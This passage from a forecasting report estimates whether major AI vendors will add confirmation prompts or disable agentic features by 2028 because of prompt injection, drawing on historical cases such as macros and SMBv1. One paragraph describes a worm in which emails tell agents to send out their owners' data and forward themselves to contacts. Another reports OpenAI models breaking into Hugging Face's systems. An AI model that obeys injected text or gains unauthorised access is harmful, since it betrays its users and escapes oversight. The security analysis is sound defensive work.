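| Vendors may withdraw the change | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **All together** | **0.34** | **0.30** |

For confirmation, the yearly rate for each class of action falls from 0.096–0.25 to 0.033–0.085. But every vendor has several classes it could restrict. If there are five (sending messages, spending money, deleting files, running code and changing account permissions), the rate for a vendor is five times as high, which gives each vendor a 28% to 57% chance of at least one new confirmation within two years.

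If the five vendors decided independently, there would be an 80% to 99% chance that at least one acts and a 14% to 63% chance that at least three do. But they watch each other and would respond to the same attacks, which makes it more likely that all of them act or that none do, so the 99% is too high.

The vendors' recent behaviour provides a rough check on the calculated range. In the 15 months or so after the first attacks on real victims, two of the five, Microsoft and Salesforce, made changes that would have passed the test. Two changes in 6.4 vendor-years implies a 46% chance per vendor over two years, which is within the range. The check is weak because less publicised changes could be missing and Salesforce is on the list partly because its change was in the news.

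Each vendor has fewer candidates for the switch-off question, because it requires turning off a whole feature. Counting one main feature per vendor gives a 25% to 53% chance that at least one of the five vendors will switch a feature off within two years. This is probably too high, since vendors often leave existing users' settings unchanged even when they change the default for new users. Amazon did not change old S3 buckets, and Microsoft plans to leave NTLM on in the versions of Windows already on sale.

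### Another case like macros, or like Zoom

One argument for expecting a long delay is that users quickly get used to risk. Willison (2025) asked in December whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing loss. He was recommending an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for what happens when organisations ignore safety rules, get away with it and gradually treat the unsafe practice as normal. Analysts have used the term to explain the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

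OpenAI's opt-in Lockdown Mode fits this view. The mode limits or turns off features including live web access, Deep Research and Agent Mode, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. The company says the mode is "not necessary for most users", but acknowledges in the same announcement that the industry's protections do not yet fully address some of the risks of connecting AI to networks. It labels the features that carry these risks "Elevated Risk" and lets users decide whether to use them, as Microsoft did with Office macros.

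Lockdown Mode also supports the opposite case. Zoom could turn on passwords and waiting rooms within weeks because it had already built them, and OpenAI has already built Lockdown Mode. OpenAI also has less drastic options. When ChatGPT uses a connected app, such as an email account, it normally runs low-risk actions without asking and may ask about sensitive ones or refuse them, according to OpenAI. An intermediate level, described in OpenAI's instructions for administrators, lets ChatGPT read from an app freely but makes it ask before changing anything. OpenAI could move everyone to that level by changing a setting, with no software to install, and the change would pass the confirmation test.

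The two sides disagree mainly about what held vendors back in the past. Central control removes the delay in shipping a change, but in the four main cases most of the wait came before the vendor had committed to making one. Vendors still have to decide that a safer default is worth the lost convenience. The macro comparison is better on that point, and it gets stronger as customers organise more work around agents. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off its permission checks or told it to stop asking about commands. The share with rules that approve some commands in advance was growing by about one percentage point a week.

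Restrictions on a few dangerous actions avoid most of this resistance because they affect few people. Vendors will probably add these restrictions quickly and leave the broader features on.

### What other forecasters expect

No published forecast covers when vendors will change their defaults. The closest is from the research company Gartner (2026), which predicted in May that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents because of weaknesses discovered only after incidents. Those would be customers' decisions about their own agents, and they could reduce the pressure on vendors, because companies that have already restricted their agents have less reason to demand a safer default.

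Most other forecasts concern attacks. They are still relevant, because an outbreak is the event most likely to change vendors' minds.

| Forecast | Date made | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Willison | January 2026 | A "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year |
| Gartner (2026) | April 2026 | 15% of companies' generative AI applications have a major security incident each year by 2029, up from 3% in 2025 |
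| Miessler (2026), in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* | August 2026 | A prompt injection worm, with conditions ripe in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Forrester's *Predictions 2026* | For 2026 | An agentic AI deployment causes a public breach and employees lose their jobs over it |

Google Cloud also expected a significant rise in prompt injection attacks on companies in 2026, but gave no figure.

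Miessler, a security writer, described how such a worm could work. An attacker collects email addresses, web forms and other places where an AI is likely to read incoming text, then waits until enough people have connected an agent to their inbox. The attacker then sends a message that tells each agent to send out its owner's data and forward the message to the owner's contacts. Melissa spread in almost the same way in 1999, except that people had to open the document.

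Miessler also described a quieter version, in which the attacker steals passwords and uses them slowly, so victims could take much longer to notice. Such attacks could delay restrictions, because steady abuse without an outbreak has rarely made vendors act faster.

Past predictions about AI agents have been wrong in both directions. In July 2025, 14 forecasters had answered *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. Their median date was July 2028, and they gave a 25% chance that it would happen before 30 January 2027. By November the estimate had moved later, to November 2028. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The research group Epoch AI argued afterwards that expert assessments and tests of hacking ability had already suggested that models with their safeguards disabled could carry out such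 an attack. The harm was modest, though. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data.

Forecasters have predicted harm from AI agents too early. In Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023), 43 forecasters estimated that someone would use an agent to do significant real-world harm by May 2024. The question was still open in June 2025, months after the date by which they had thought such harm 75% likely. Willison says that every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that he has been wrong each time.

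Researchers who expected little harm from prompt injection have been more accurate so far. In *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked 22 researchers for the worst outcome they expected from prompt injection that year. About half named malicious code and about half named stolen data, but several expected little harm. Yiming Zhang guessed that damage would be less than $10 million by the end of 2025 because people would not give agents enough access. Javier Rando thought criminals would find easier ways to make money. Zhang's reason is weaker now that so many people let agents act unsupervised, but Rando's still holds. In August 2026 the security organisation OWASP ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language models although it had found few real incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

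The older cases give a figure between these views. The time from first exploitation to mass exploitation was 3.6 years for macros, about 3.5 for AutoRun, 7.2 for Flash and 1.1 for SMBv1. Four outbreaks in a combined 15.4 years or so is 0.26 a year, which implies a 40% chance of one within two years. This could be too high, because all four cases are famous for having had an outbreak. It could also be too low, because a worm that spreads through agents would not need anyone to open a file or plug in a drive.

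### Final estimates

The table combines the 40% chance of an outbreak with separate estimates for what vendors would do with and without one. An outbreak would fall on average about halfway through the period, leaving vendors roughly a year to respond. In each of the first two years after an outbreak, vendors changed about half of the older defaults that remained. The ranges also account for the adjusted rates above.

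| Question, to 31 December 2028 | With an outbreak | Without an outbreak | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five vendors requires confirmation for a new class of action | 97% | 85% | 90% | 80–95% |
| At least three of the five do | 55% | 20% | 35% | 20–50% |
| At least one switches off an agentic feature for existing users | 50% | 15% | 30% | 15–45% |

The 90% is high mainly because the test is easy to pass. Five companies release updates often, and their agents take several kinds of action, so each company has many chances to add one prompt. A yes would not mean agents had become more restricted overall, because the same vendor could remove ten other prompts in the meantime.

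Several events should change these estimates:

- A worm or another mass attack through agents should move them to the figures in the outbreak column. If it comes in the last months of 2028, the increase should be much smaller.
- If an automated reviewer lets through an attack that causes serious, public losses, the majority estimate should rise by about 10 points. Vendors would then have lost their main argument for asking people less often.
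- If vendors or the CVE Program begin to treat a missing confirmation as a vulnerability in its own right, all three should rise by about 5 points. Microsoft changed existing computers when it classified the RC4 default that way.
- A finding by the European Commission about what agents may do on customers' computers would deserve a similar increase. A finding limited to the labs' own tests would deserve almost none.
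- If Google, Microsoft or OpenAI follows Anthropic in making automated review the default across its main products, the majority estimate should fall to about 25%.
- A dependable way for models to separate instructions from the material they read would lower all three estimates, because vendors would have much less reason to restrict anything.

If no outbreak has happened by the end of 2027, the chance of one in the remaining year falls to about 23%. The majority estimate should then drop to about 25% and the switch-off estimate to about 20%, unless vendors have already begun to make these changes.
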